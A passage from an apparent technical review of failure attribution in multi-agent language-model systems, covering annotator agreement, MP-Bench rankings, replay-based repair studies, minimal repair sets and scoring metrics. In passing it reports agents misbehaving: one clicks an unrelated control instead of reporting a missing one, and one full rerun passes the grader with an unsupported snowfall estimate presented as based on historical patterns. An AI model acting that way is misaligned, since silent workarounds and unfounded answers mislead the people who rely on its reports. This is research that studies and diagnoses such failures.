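- In five runs, it was unclear which of two agents was at fault. In one, the Orchestrator told WebSurfer to click a control that did not exist, and WebSurfer clicked an unrelated one instead of reporting the problem.
- In seven runs, the reviewers found no clear error at the labelled step.

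Experts disagree about the repeated attempts mainly because the failure had several causes. In the case of the faulty click, both agents erred, and choosing between them also depends on the standard one expects each role to meet. The seven runs without a clear error could reflect different standards or labelling mistakes.

The judging models did worse on the doubtful labels. GPT-4o found 44% of the 15 steps whose labels Ma and colleagues accepted and 24% of the 14 whose labels they doubted. GPT-5 found 53% and 7%. The groups are small, though, and Ma and colleagues noticed the problem with the labels while comparing them with models' answers, so they may have looked harder at labels that the models had missed.

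### Agreement under a shared rule

Other teams report fairly high agreement when annotators follow a common rule for choosing one step. On all the measures used here, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. In the first, independent round of labelling for TraceElephant, Chen and colleagues measured agreement of 0.72 on the agent and 0.64 on the step. *TrajAudit* (2026), which covers coding agents, reports 0.78 for the earliest decisive step. Qi and colleagues report 0.91 on one set of runs and 0.674 on another, but the second figure covers only the 86 runs in which at least two of three annotators agreed on the step.

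A shared rule can produce agreement without identifying every cause, as when the earliest-error rule blames only B for the "match" run.

The remaining disagreements are often large. *LongRCA Bench* (2026), which introduced the collection of long runs mentioned in the first section, reports 185 pairs of human labels that differ on which step failed. The two steps were within five of each other in only 31 pairs (16.8%).

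### Three experts, every step

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduced MP-Bench, a benchmark that keeps the disagreements instead of resolving them. It contains 289 runs on tasks from GAIA and AssistantBench, the same sources that Who&When used. Magentic-One produced 169 of the runs, which average 33 steps, and teams assembled by CaptainAgent produced the other 120, which average eight.

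The researchers hired three experts with between five and more than ten years of experience in AI through the freelancing site Upwork, after an interview and a trial annotation. Each independently annotated all 289 runs, which took about 115 hours. For every step, they recorded whether the action was incorrect and, if so, why and what the agent should have done. They received no guidance on which strategy the agents should have followed. In one example from the paper, one analyst expects the agents to search the web first, while another accepts an attempt to solve the task with code.

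MP-Bench ranks the steps in each run by consensus rate, the share of experts who marked the step, and leaves out steps that nobody marked. Of the marked steps, 56.1% were marked by one expert, 27.8% by two and 16.2% by all three. These shares imply that when one expert marked a step, each of the other two also marked it about 48% of the time on average.

This is less agreement than in the studies above, but the percentages leave out every step that all three experts considered correct. Suppose one step in five received a mark. The experts would then agree completely on 83% of all steps, because they would all accept 80% and all reject 3%. *CatchBench* (2026) reports 89.1% agreement for another dataset, AgentProcessBench, whose annotators also judged every step, as correct, neutral or incorrect. Including the steps that everyone accepted may partly explain that higher figure.

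### Different standards or missed errors?

MP-Bench calls the marked steps "failure-inducing", but its annotation guide required the experts only to judge whether each action was correct and to mark every repetition of an error. They did not have to decide whether a mistake affected the outcome, and Qi and colleagues' count of local errors showed that agents often repair their mistakes before a run ends. Differences between the experts' marks therefore show disagreement about which steps were wrong, not about which steps caused the failure.

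According to In and colleagues, the marks show that failure attribution inherently depends on perspective. Some of the disagreement may instead be oversight, especially in a run of 33 steps with repeated errors. Suppose all three experts had the same standard, 12% of the marked steps were obvious to everyone, and each expert noticed any other error one time in three. Then 55.6% of the marked steps would have one mark, 27.8% would have two and 16.6% would have three, almost exactly what MP-Bench found. Experts probably don't miss two out of three subtle errors, so oversight is unlikely to be the whole explanation, but the percentages alone can't rule it out.

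The experts' written reasons are better evidence. If two experts recommend incompatible actions at the same step, they have different standards. If an expert left a step unmarked but agrees it was wrong after reading a colleague's reason, that expert had probably missed the error. A second round of labelling could have separated these cases. Instead, the researchers had GPT-5.1 merge the experts' reasons into one explanation per step.

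### How MP-Bench scores a model

Each model reads a run three times, each time listing all the errors it finds. MP-Bench ranks the steps by how many of the three lists include them, then compares this ranking with the experts'.

The comparison uses normalized discounted cumulative gain (nDCG), a measure common in search engine research. A step earns more credit if more experts marked it, and less if the model ranks it further down. If r experts marked the step at place p, the exponential version gives it a credit of (2^r − 1)/log₂(p + 1). nDCG divides the total credit by the highest total that any ranking could earn, so a perfect ranking scores 1. nDCG@5 counts only the first five places.

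For example, suppose that all three experts mark B and C in the "match" run, two mark checker E, and one marks planner A:

- The best ranking is B, C, E, A, which earns 7 + 4.42 + 1.5 + 0.43 = 13.35.
- A judge that lists E, B, C earns 3 + 4.42 + 3.5 = 10.92, so its score is 0.82.
- A judge that lists only B earns 7, so its score is 0.52.

If the Who&When label were B, the judge with the lower nDCG would have the right answer, and the other judge's first choice would be wrong.

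The table gives nDCG@5 with exponential credit. The random baseline is much higher on the automatically assembled teams because their runs are short.

| Model | Magentic-One runs | CaptainAgent runs |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.128 | 0.315 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.294 | 0.668 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.375 | 0.784 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 0.425 | 0.703 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.431 | 0.676 |
| o3-mini | 0.437 | 0.394 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.440 | 0.789 |

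Every model beats the random baseline, though o3-mini does so only narrowly on the CaptainAgent runs. GPT-5.1 also graded the models' explanations against the experts' on a scale of 1 to 10, and the averages ranged from 6.1 to 8.3. The models' ranking changed little when GPT-4.1 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded instead, but GPT-5.1 consistently ranked its own explanations first on the CaptainAgent runs.

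### Does the format explain the poor scores?

In and colleagues conclude that language models' poor results on Who&When came from the benchmark's assumptions, not from a lack of ability. Their scores do not establish this. Because nDCG gives credit for several steps, a score of 0.44 is not comparable with a step accuracy of 14%. A fair test would score the same models' answers to the same runs with both measures, which they do not do.

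The models they tested are also newer than GPT-4o, the main judge in the original experiments, and newer models do much better even in the old format. When Zheng and colleagues asked five closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic for a single step, accuracy was 43–52% on algorithm-generated runs and 25–39% on hand-crafted ones. Those tests apparently used an easier part of the dataset, so they overstate the improvement. Still, accuracy improved without a change in the answer format, so the format can't have caused all of the earlier failures.

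Accuracy also depends on the prompt. Ma and colleagues raised GPT-4o's step accuracy on the hand-crafted runs from 6% to 24% by numbering the steps in the log and adding a short reminder of the annotators' guideline. They report the two changes together, so the effect of the reminder alone is unknown. But the increase supports the suspicion that some judges had been using a different criterion from the annotators.

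The original scores may also have looked worse than they were. Zhang and colleagues estimated that random guessing would score 19.1% on the algorithm-generated runs, which is hard to reconcile with an average length of 8.7 steps. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* puts it at 12.0%, so the original judges were slightly above chance even without the reference answer. However, always picking the first step scores 15.9%, about the same as those judges. In the same audit, GPT-4o scored 30.2% on these runs and 17.2% on the hand-crafted ones, also without the reference answer.

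Experts may also disagree because they have to guess what an agent saw. Chen and colleagues estimate that developers could not reliably attribute at least 21% of the Who&When failures, because the logs contain only what the agents wrote and not the inputs they received. On TraceElephant, their judge found 30% of the labelled steps with the full record and 17% without the inputs and system details.

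Finally, In and colleagues argue that repeated sampling brings out different perspectives in a model, much as different experts do. They raised the temperature, a setting that makes a model's answers more varied, from 0 to 1. Across both types of run, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score rose only from 0.587 to 0.592, and GPT-5.1's stayed at 0.552. Combining three models from different families helped more, raising the best score on the Magentic-One runs from 0.440 to 0.496. The gain could come from complementary perspectives, but combining judges also cancels some of their individual mistakes.

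The single label probably lowers the scores, since it marks some defensible answers as wrong. The size of the effect is unknown, because newer models, better prompts and fuller logs raise scores even when the format stays the same.

### Why a ranked list is not enough

Unlike a single label, a ranked list can include both B and C for the same run, but it doesn't show how their errors combined.

Suppose all three experts mark both solvers, B and C, in the "match" run and the "sum" run. Each solver then has a consensus rate of 100% in both runs, so the two lists are identical. Yet correcting one solver is enough in the "match" run, while both must be corrected in the "sum" run. The "highest" run also gives this list, although D discarded C's figure.

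The order of the list can also mislead. Steps with the highest consensus should be repaired first, according to In and colleagues, but the consensus rate measures how many experts recognised an error, not how much the error mattered. Three experts could mark an obvious miscount that no later decision used, while an error that only one expert understood would rank near the bottom, even if correcting it alone would save the run.

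Adding experts would make the ranking more stable, but it would not solve this problem as long as each expert judges one step at a time. The experts would also have to say which corrections work alone and which work only together.

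## How much one correction repairs

Labeling one error per failed run could still be a fair approximation if correcting a single step usually makes the run succeed. Researchers test this by replay, rerunning the system from a chosen step with or without changing that step.

### How a replay works

Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, built a replay tool called SymTrace for three multi-agent frameworks: AG2, CrewAI and Magentic-One. It works in four stages:

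1. **Record.** During the original run, SymTrace saves every request to a model or tool, along with the response.
2. **Rebuild.** On replay, the system starts again from the beginning. SymTrace checks each request against the recorded one and returns the saved response. If a request does not match, the replay stops.
3. **Intervene.** At the chosen step, SymTrace adds a repair instruction to the request and sends it to the live model.
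4. **Continue.** All later requests go to live models and tools, and the benchmark's grader scores the new outcome.

The system therefore reaches the chosen step with the same history, so nothing earlier can explain a different outcome. But the replay does not restore the outside world. If an agent created a web page before the chosen step, SymTrace returns the saved confirmation without creating the page again, and a later step may need the page.

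Everything after the chosen step can vary when a run is replayed. In one case, three replays of the same history gave three different unsupported answers, even though Luan and colleagues had set the temperature to 0. In another, Wikipedia answered a request during the original run but rejected it during the replay because it had received too many requests.

### Why a run can succeed without a correction

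A failed run may succeed on a second attempt because the model writes something different or a website responds differently. Successful runs can also fail when repeated. Luan and colleagues reran 54 successful runs three times each without changing anything, and 85 of the 162 reruns failed. One success or failure is therefore weak evidence of how a system usually does on a task.

To measure what a correction contributes, a study has to compare it with replays that leave the step alone:

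effect of correcting step t = P(success with step t corrected) − P(success with step t unchanged)

Both probabilities refer to replays from step t in which all later steps run live.

Suppose a developer replays the "match" run from solver B's step, and solver C now gets the right answer, 100, in 30% of replays. If the developer leaves B's wrong answer of 120 in place, aggregator D detects a disagreement whenever C returns 100, queries again and gets the right figure, so 30% of the replays succeed. If the developer corrects B's answer to 100, every replay succeeds. The correction therefore raises the success rate by 70 percentage points.

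In the "sum" run, every replay fails if B's 50 is left in place. If it is corrected to 40, the replay succeeds whenever C returns the right part, which again happens 30% of the time. The measured effect is 30 percentage points, although the original run needed two corrections. The control does not remove this kind of luck, because C's improvement makes the run succeed only if B is also corrected. To find out whether correcting B alone would have fixed the original run, the developer would have to reuse C's recorded 75, and the total would then be 115 every time, which is still wrong.

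The measured repair rate also depends on how a study counts successes. If a correction has a 30% chance of working on each replay, at least one of three replays succeeds 66% of the time. *VERSE* (2026), a study of coding agents, counts a repair only if a second replay also succeeds, which would happen 9% of the time in this example. *Causal Agent Replay* compares distributions of outcomes, which would show the 30% success rate directly.

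AgenTracer accepts the first correction that works, without testing whether correcting a later step would also work. If C happened to answer correctly, AgenTracer could therefore label B's step in the "sum" run as the single decisive error. According to *Diagnosis-Driven Automatic Repair for Agentic Workflow via Symbolic Inference* (2026), AgenTracer's dataset also includes injected faults. Removing an injected fault is a known repair, so those runs are weak evidence of how often one correction is enough for naturally occurring failures.

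### Corrections compared with unchanged replays

In *MASIF*, Huang, Narechania and Sinha (2026) studied local errors that do not decide a run's outcome on their own. A judge model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, found at least one such error in 54.3% of successful runs and 75.2% of failed runs. The study compared corrected and unchanged replays from the same step.

The replays used 50 successful and 50 failed runs from each of seven combinations of system and benchmark. At each error, the replay either kept the original step or replaced it with a correction written by Gemini 3.1 Pro, and then the system continued. The table shows how many failed runs succeeded on replay and how often the originally successful runs succeeded again without a correction.

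| System and benchmark | Failed runs rescued, unchanged | Failed runs rescued, corrected | Added by correction (95% interval) | Successful runs that succeeded again, unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathChat, MMLU | 1.0% | 42.0% | +41.0 (28.6 to 53.8) | 100.0% |
| ChatDev, MMLU | 8.0% | 35.8% | +27.8 (15.8 to 39.9) | 96.3% |
| MetaGPT, MMLU | 1.0% | 47.2% | +46.2 (33.0 to 60.0) | 98.0% |
| MathChat, OlympiadBench | 28.0% | 51.0% | +23.0 (7.9 to 38.4) | 82.0% |
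| MathChat, GSMPlus | 42.1% | 49.4% | +7.3 (−3.0 to 17.7) | 89.3% |
| Magentic-One, GAIA | 2.7% | 7.6% | +4.9 (−2.9 to 12.8) | 36.7% |
| MrlX, BrowseComp-Plus | 9.5% | 5.8% | −3.7 (−11.0 to 2.5) | 40.2% |

Corrections clearly helped in four of the seven combinations. On average across the seven, 34.1% of failed runs succeeded when replayed with a correction and 13.2% when replayed without one. With no control, the measured effect of corrections would therefore include many successes that would have happened anyway. The success rate without a correction was highest, at 42.1%, for MathChat on GSMPlus, a set of school maths problems.

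Most successful runs of Magentic-One and MrlX, which both do web research, failed when replayed unchanged. Even a perfect correction would therefore often have ended in failure, so the low rates for these two systems do not show that their failures needed several corrections.

The high rates on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, are surprising because the judge had classified the corrected errors as not decisive. The judge may often have been wrong about which errors mattered. The corrections may also have done more than fix the error. Huang and colleagues instructed Gemini 3.1 Pro to fix only the identified error, but it is probably stronger than the models that ran the agents, and one message can contain most of the solution to a multiple-choice question.

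These results cannot show how often a run had several corrections that would each have worked. A run with two errors counted as half a success if only one of the two corrections rescued it, so the share of runs that at least one correction could rescue may be higher than the table suggests.

### One guided correction for 536 web failures

Luan and colleagues collected 536 failed runs on 200 web tasks. Their repair method checks for four symptoms: a violated task constraint, repeated or stalled progress, an unresolved technical problem, and a mismatch between plan, action and outcome. When a step looks suspicious enough, the method replays the run from there with an instruction that suits the symptom. For example, it prompts an agent that keeps repeating itself to take an action that makes progress.

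The researchers compared this method with replays from a random step or the last step, both run without evidence of what had gone wrong, and with three ways of restarting the whole task.

| Method | Attempts allowed | Failed runs rescued |
|---|---|---|
| Guided correction at a suspicious step | 1 | 20.15% |
| Full rerun without guidance | 3 | 6.90% |
| Full rerun after the system reflects on its failed answer | 3 | 4.29% |
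| Full rerun with advice from a critic model | 3 | 3.73% |
| Replay from a random step | 1 | 3.73% |
| Replay from the last step | 1 | 1.31% |

One guided correction rescued 108 runs and left 428 unrepaired. The closest control is the replay from a random step, although it usually started from a different step than the guided correction did. Comparing the two suggests that the diagnosis added about 16 points. The experiment does not separate the benefit of choosing the right step from the benefit of the instruction. VERSE reports that reading a coding agent's log reveals the kind of failure far more reliably than it reveals which step failed, so the instruction could account for much of the gain.

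Full reruns sometimes succeeded without fixing the problem. One task was to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve from 2014 to 2023, but the system could not extract the weather data it needed. In a full rerun, the system still lacked the data, but the grader accepted its answer of 30%, which the system said was based on general historical patterns.

Each run received only one guided correction, so the study does not show whether a different correction would also have worked. The annotators marked the earliest step where someone could have acted on the error. Luan and colleagues caution against treating the error's main symptom as a unique root cause.

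*On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures* (2026) found that code generation experiments also need controls. When a model could not see the failing test, its repair attempts were no more productive than writing new programs from scratch with the same budget.

### Several corrections for the same run

Ma and colleagues' method, DoVer, tries more than one correction per run. It divides a failed run wherever the system made a new plan and proposes one step in each part as the faulty one. For each proposed step, it rewrites the plan or an instruction at that step and replays the run three times, testing each correction separately from the others.

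On the Magentic-One tasks from Who&When, 17.6% of DoVer's corrected replays succeeded. The rate was 27.5% on an easier set of GAIA questions and 49.0% for MathChat on GSMPlus. These are shares of replays, not of failed runs. The GSMPlus rate also excludes the 73 of 214 failed runs for which DoVer produced no correction.

The GSMPlus result is hard to interpret because Ma and colleagues did not replay the runs unchanged. MathChat had solved 2,186 of the 2,400 problems on its first attempt, so it probably could have solved some of the remaining 214 on a second. The 49.0% is also close to the 42.1% that Huang and colleagues found for unchanged replays of the same system and benchmark, although the two studies probably used different models. Luck is a less likely explanation for DoVer's results with Magentic-One, because Huang and colleagues' unchanged replays rescued only 2.7% of that system's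 failed runs.

Of DoVer's 234 corrections to Magentic-One runs, 49 (20.9%) led to success in at least two of three replays. Another 123 were inconclusive, often because the agents did not follow the new instruction. In one case, DoVer told WebSurfer to go straight to the bottom of an article, but WebSurfer had no tool for doing so. After Ma and colleagues added that tool and improved the handling of PDF files, DoVer rescued three previously inconclusive runs that new instructions alone had not fixed.

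Ma and colleagues report that several different corrections can each rescue the same run, and they cite this as a reason not to name a single step. They do not say how often this happens.

*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) measured how often one correction repairs a failed run, though only for agents working alone. For each step of a failed run, a language model proposed three small edits, and the step scored 1 if any of them led to success and 0 otherwise. This rescued 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7%), ranging from 21.9% on difficult web questions to 52.4% on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems.

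The overall rate is probably too high as a measure of what one correction repairs, for three reasons:

- **No unchanged replays.** A run of ten steps gets 30 chances to succeed. If each had a 2% chance of succeeding by luck, at least one would do so 45% of the time.
- **Predicted outcomes.** On three of the four benchmarks, a language model predicted whether the edited run would succeed. In a manual check of the two web benchmarks, 90.9% and 86.2% of the repairs that reviewers could judge were correct.
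- **Access to the answer.** The model that wrote the edits saw the correct answer, with an instruction not to use it directly. Without the answer, the success rate per edit fell by 21 points on one web benchmark and 6 on the other, but it did not fall on the maths or programming tasks.

The fourth benchmark, MBPP, consists of Python programming tasks, and its tests ran on the edited programs. Single edits repaired 41.2% of the failures. Self-Refine, a method in which a model criticises and rewrites its whole answer, repaired 80.3% of its own failures on the same benchmark. Many programs may therefore have needed more than a small change to one step.

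Bonagiri and colleagues write that most of the repaired runs had only one or two steps that scored 1. Their appendix suggests otherwise for GSM8K. In a test on 100 failed runs with five edits per step, 615 of the 825 steps had at least two edits that worked. That averages more than six steps per run where an edit could apparently have rescued the run. The predicted outcomes may overstate how often edits work, but they would have to be wrong very often for most of these runs to have only one repair.

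A run can have several repairs even if it contains only one original mistake. If an agent calculates a wrong price and uses it in the next three steps, substituting the right price at any of those steps may correct the final answer.

### Is one label a fair approximation?

These studies do not support the claim that one correction usually rescues a failed multi-agent run. The highest rescue rate Huang and colleagues found was 51.0%, and the same runs succeeded 28.0% of the time when replayed unchanged. Luan and colleagues' guided corrections rescued about a fifth of their failed runs.

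The remaining failures may still have had a single cause each. The method may have chosen the wrong step or written a poor correction, or an agent may have made a new mistake later in the replay. Showing that a run needed two corrections would require replaying it with both, but these studies tested corrections one at a time.

When a correction does work consistently, and unchanged replays do not, the correction is a sufficient repair, but the corrected step may not be the only cause or the only place to repair the run. In the film example, correcting Assistant's miscount at step 16 would give the right answer of six films, but so would correcting the final answer at step 19. The mistake began at step 16, which is a good reason to label that step, but replay can't distinguish the two steps because both corrections would succeed.

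## Answers that list several errors or repairs

A replay method that also tests combinations of corrections can find all the minimal repair sets of a run. The "match" run has two, {B} and {C}, and the "sum" run has one, {B, C}, so these sets also show how the errors combine.

### From causes to repairs

Suppose a run contains three errors, a, b and c, and fails if a and b are both present or if c is present. The failure has two minimal sufficient causes, {a, b} and {c}, and a repair has to correct at least one error from each. The minimal repair sets are therefore {a, c} and {b, c}.

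The general rule comes from research on faulty devices. *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (Reiter, 1987) starts from a description of how a device should work and an observation of what it did. A diagnosis is a minimal group of faulty components that would explain the observation. A conflict set is a group of components that cannot all be working normally, given the observation. A hitting set contains at least one member of every conflict set. Reiter proves that the diagnoses are exactly the minimal hitting sets.

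One of his examples is a circuit that adds three binary digits using five gates. Both outputs are wrong, and the minimal conflict sets are {X1, X2} and {X1, A2, O1}. X1 belongs to both sets, so a fault in X1 alone could explain the outputs. If X1 works, X2 must be faulty, along with A2 or O1. The diagnoses are {X1}, {X2, A2} and {X2, O1}.

The same reasoning applies to errors in a failed run. A group of errors is a sufficient cause if the run fails whenever all of them stay uncorrected. A repair works only if it corrects at least one error in every such group. *Efficiently Explaining CSPs with Unsatisfiable Subset Optimization* (2021) states this rule for constraint problems in both directions, so a developer can also work back from repairs to causes. For example, the minimal sets that share an error with both repairs, {a, c} and {b, c}, are {c} and {a, b}, the two sufficient causes.

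The rule assumes that adding an error to a failing run never makes it succeed. It can fail if errors cancel out, as they would if B happened to return 25 in the "sum" run. Correcting only B would then turn a success into a failure.

Repair sets also carry less information about causes than the tests of actual causation. The "highest" and "sum" runs have the same repair set, {B, C}, although D discarded C's figure in the "highest" run. But repair sets can be more useful than degrees of responsibility. In the run with three errors, every repair must include c, while a and b are interchangeable, yet all three errors have a degree of 1/2.

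### When a single error is enough

Reiter also explains that engineers prefer diagnoses with one faulty component because they normally expect components to fail independently, which makes one fault more likely than two. He shows that a single component can explain the observation only if it belongs to every conflict set. Similarly, correcting a single error in a failed run can prevent the failure only if that error belongs to every sufficient cause.

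The case for preferring single-fault explanations is weaker for language-model agents. Qi and colleagues counted 7.6 local errors per failed run, and solvers that use the same model may misread a question in the same way.

More evidence can also rule out every single-fault diagnosis. In another of Reiter's examples, a device with three multipliers and two adders gives one wrong output. Two of the four diagnoses contain a single component. An engineer then measures the output of the second multiplier and finds 5 instead of 6. This rules out all four diagnoses, and each of the four that replace them contains three components. A more detailed log could similarly overturn a single-error label.

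### Needed errors and needed repairs

If a failure occurs only when two errors are both present, the errors are joint but their repairs are alternatives, because fixing either one is enough. If either error alone is enough to cause the failure, the errors are alternatives and the run needs both repairs.

| Run | How the errors combine | Minimal sufficient causes | Minimal repair sets |
|---|---|---|---|
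| "match" | Failure needs both | {B, C} | {B}, {C} |
| "sum" | Either is enough | {B}, {C} | {B, C} |
| Three errors | (a and b) or c | {a, b}, {c} | {a, c}, {b, c} |

*Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) names its test cases after the repairs. Under that scheme the "sum" run would be "Joint-AND" and the "match" run "Alternative-OR", whereas a lawyer would call the "match" run the one with joint causation.

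"Minimal" has more than one meaning. Bonagiri and colleagues use it for the smallest text edit to one step, measured by how many tokens stay in the same position. They select one such edit as the repair, but an edit can be minimal in this sense even if the run has five other possible repairs. Their measure is sensitive to position, since adding one word at the start of a message shifts every token after it.

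### Graph-Constrained Joint Replay

Li and colleagues developed a method, Graph-Constrained Joint Replay (GCJR), that searches for all the minimal repair sets of up to two messages. It needs a graph of which messages depended on which, a list of candidate messages, and a clean replacement for each candidate. The search has four stages:

1. Slicing removes candidates that have no path to the failure in the graph.
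2. GCJR lists every remaining message as a possible repair, along with certain pairs. The two messages in a pair must come from different agents, neither may depend on the other, and both must feed into a later step that combines at least two inputs.
3. GCJR replays the unchanged run to check that it still fails, then tests each single replacement.
4. It drops every pair that contains a successful single replacement, because such a pair cannot be minimal, and replays the rest.

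In the "sum" run with the solvers' messages as candidates, replacing only B's 50 or only C's 75 fails, but replacing both succeeds, so the answer is {B, C}. In the "match" run, either replacement alone succeeds, and GCJR never tests the pair.

The answer depends on which candidates are listed. If the list for the "sum" run also included D's message, replacing 125 with 100 would be enough to make the run succeed, although D made no mistake.

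Li and colleagues tested the method on 120 simulated workflows in which a planner feeds two solvers and an aggregator combines their results. In 90 of them, the repair was a single message, a pair of parallel messages, or a choice between two single messages. The other 30 needed a pair in which one message depended on the other, a case GCJR does not cover. The table shows the share of the 90 cases in which each method found exactly the right repair sets.

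| Method | Cases that need two repairs | All 90 cases | Average replays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search of singles and pairs | 100% | 100% | 56.3 |
| GCJR | 100% | 100% | 25.3 |
| Single-message replay | 0% | 66.7% | 10.7 |
| Replay of messages close together in the log | 10.0% | 70.0% | 14.4 |
| Two messages with the highest Shapley values | 100% | 33.3% | 3,285.3 |

Single-message replay solves every case that has a single-message repair, but none that need two. The Shapley method always returns two messages, so it gives the same answer whether the run needs both repairs or either one would be enough. Its first answer restored success in every case, but two thirds of its answers contained an unnecessary message. This comes as much from the cut-off at two messages as from Shapley values, which *Causal Agent Replay* also uses to share credit among interacting steps.

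GCJR's perfect score was largely guaranteed. Li and colleagues prove that it returns exactly the minimal repair sets among the singles and pairs it allows, and they count the exhaustive search's result as the correct answer. The experiment mainly shows that the 90 cases fit GCJR's restrictions and that these restrictions reduce the number of replays by 55.1%.

The researchers also ran 24 arithmetic cases with four agents based on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model. A program gave the solvers correct results, and the researchers then corrupted the number that one or both solvers sent. GCJR again found every repair set. A judge that read only the log found none of the repairs that needed two messages.

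The search was very small. Each case had three candidates, one of them irrelevant, giving seven options to test. Exhaustive search tested each option three times, using 21 model calls, while GCJR averaged ten. After GCJR discarded the irrelevant candidate, only B, C and the pair of B and C remained.

### What the search leaves out

Li and colleagues knew the clean messages because they had introduced the corruptions themselves. In a naturally occurring failure, someone has to write the replacement messages, and a replay may then fail only because a replacement was poor.

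GCJR's restrictions on pairs exclude many real failures. In the Unlambda puzzle, WebSurfer's incomplete definitions passed through the Orchestrator to Assistant, so each error led to the next and GCJR would not test any two of them together. It returned no repair for any of the 30 simulated cases with this structure. It would also find no repair when five solvers all return the same wrong answer, because a correct majority needs three repairs, or for the cost estimate that twenty small increases pushed over the limit. Checker E's missing objection is not a candidate for repair, because the graph contains only messages and actions that occurred.

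The graph also has to be nearly complete. When Li and colleagues hid a random 10% of its edges, the share of exactly correct answers fell from 100% to 55.2%. The slice still contained at least one correct repair set in 73.3% of cases, although the rules for pairs could exclude it.

Chance successes become a bigger problem as the search grows. Suppose unchanged replays of a 50-step run succeed 10% of the time, and a repair counts if it works in at least two of three replays. A useless change then passes 2.8% of the time, so testing all 1,275 singles and pairs would produce more than thirty false repairs. A false single repair can also hide a real pair, because GCJR skips any pair that contains it. Li and colleagues largely avoided this problem by using a deterministic simulator and setting the model's temperature to 0. GCJR replays the unchanged run, but only to check that it falls below the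 same pass mark. *Repairs for Whom?* (2026) uses a stricter standard, the net gain of a repair over plain resampling.

### Lists of errors in TRAIL

Another approach is to list the errors in a run without testing any repairs. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for this task with 148 annotated runs. In most of them, a manager agent and a search agent carry out web research tasks from GAIA. In the rest, a single agent repairs software. Annotators found 841 errors, an average of 5.68 per run, and recorded the category, location, evidence and impact of each.

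Many of these errors are minor. Formatting mistakes and failures to follow instructions make up 353 of the 841. In one example, an agent printed a program's whole output despite an instruction to print no more than 500 characters. To bring out errors, Deshpande and colleagues had added constraints like this to the software agent's instructions. The benchmark therefore lists errors whether or not they affected a run's outcome.

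The task is hard for judges partly because the logs are long. The software logs average over 600,000 tokens, and three of the eight models could not process them at all. In 2025, the best model, a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, got both the category and the location right 18.3% of the time on the GAIA runs and 5.0% of the time on the software runs.

### EDGE

*EDGE* (Hou, Pitre and colleagues, 2026) tries to improve such lists by using the fact that some errors tend to follow others. The method builds a graph of error categories from annotated runs, with an edge from category A to category B if A usually comes first and B is more common in runs that contain A.

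Hou and colleagues then test the more promising edges. To test an edge from error A to error B, a language model rewrites the step containing A, and the run continues with the original tool outputs. The edge counts as validated if B disappears often enough. On TRAIL, for example, correcting formatting errors reduced later failures to handle context. These tests show whether one error leads to another, but not whether a correction would make the run succeed.

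To diagnose a run, a judge first reads the log together with the graph and lists the errors it finds. EDGE then looks up which other error categories tend to follow those errors, and the judge checks the log for them in a second call.

The table shows scores without and with EDGE for five of the eight models in the main experiment. The F1 score combines precision (the share of listed errors that are correct) with recall (the share of true errors that the judge lists). The joint score requires both the category and the location to be right. On MAST, the taxonomy of 14 failure modes from Cemri and colleagues, the judge only has to identify which of 13 categories occurred in each run.

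| Model | TRAIL, GAIA runs: F1 | TRAIL, GAIA runs: joint | TRAIL, software runs: joint | MAST: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33.5 → 42.1 | 13.7 → 15.3 | 1.4 → 2.0 | 35.0 → 41.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.1 → 30.3 | 12.7 → 7.4 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 24.4 → 40.3 |
| GPT-4o | 18.7 → 28.3 | 2.5 → 2.0 | 1.3 → 0.0 | 22.9 → 30.0 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 25.8 → 37.2 | 4.6 → 9.5 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 17.8 → 27.2 |
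| Mistral Small 3.1 | 24.1 → 34.2 | 3.8 → 12.3 | 1.6 → 0.9 | 37.7 → 38.3 |

EDGE usually helps a judge name the error categories but helps much less with locating the errors. Hou and colleagues attribute this to the graph, which records which errors occur together but not where. The best joint score on the GAIA runs, 15.3%, is below the 18.3% that Deshpande and colleagues reported for the preview of the same model, so the set-up can affect the score more than the graph does.

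Hou and colleagues built the graph from all the annotated runs, including the ones they tested on. When they rebuilt it from 80% of the runs and tested two models on the rest, F1 still rose by 8.4 and 2.4 points on TRAIL and by 1.9 and 12.4 points on MAST. The gains therefore do not depend on building the graph from the test runs, although only 25 TRAIL runs were left for testing and each score comes from a single trial.

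Even a perfect list would share the weakness of MP-Bench's rankings, since it would not show how the errors combine.

### Scoring a list

Scoring a single label only means comparing two numbers, but a list needs a rule for answers that are partly right.

Li and colleagues use exact match, which gives credit only if the answer lists all the minimal repair sets and nothing else. They also measure partial overlap, which can be calculated as the number of repair sets shared by the answer and the truth, divided by the number that appear in either. The next table applies both measures to the run with three errors, whose repair sets are {a, c} and {b, c}.

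| Answer | Exact match | Overlap | Does the first set restore success? |
|---|---|---|---|
| {a, c} and {b, c} | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| {a, c} | 0 | 1/2 | Yes |
| {a, b, c} | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| {c} | 0 | 0 | No |

The answer {c} gets no credit even though every repair includes c. Scoring individual errors instead would give {c} partial credit, but it would also give {a, b, c} a perfect score and score "correct B or C" the same as "correct B and C".

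A score that counted only whether the repair works would reward a method for replacing every message in the run. Li and colleagues therefore also check whether replacing fewer messages would have worked. Scores for lists of errors need to penalize false entries for the same reason. The ranking measure nDCG does not, since wrong steps listed after all the right ones do not lower the score.

A judge that gives the same answers for every run can score well on MAST by either accuracy or F1. In the test set, the correct answer is yes for 30.5% of the yes-or-no decisions about categories. A judge that always said no would therefore be 69.5% accurate, which Hou and colleagues note is higher than the accuracy of any method in their main results. A judge that named all 13 categories for every run would have 100% recall and about 30.5% precision. Its F1 would be at least 46.7, compared with a highest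 MAST score of 41.6 in the main results.

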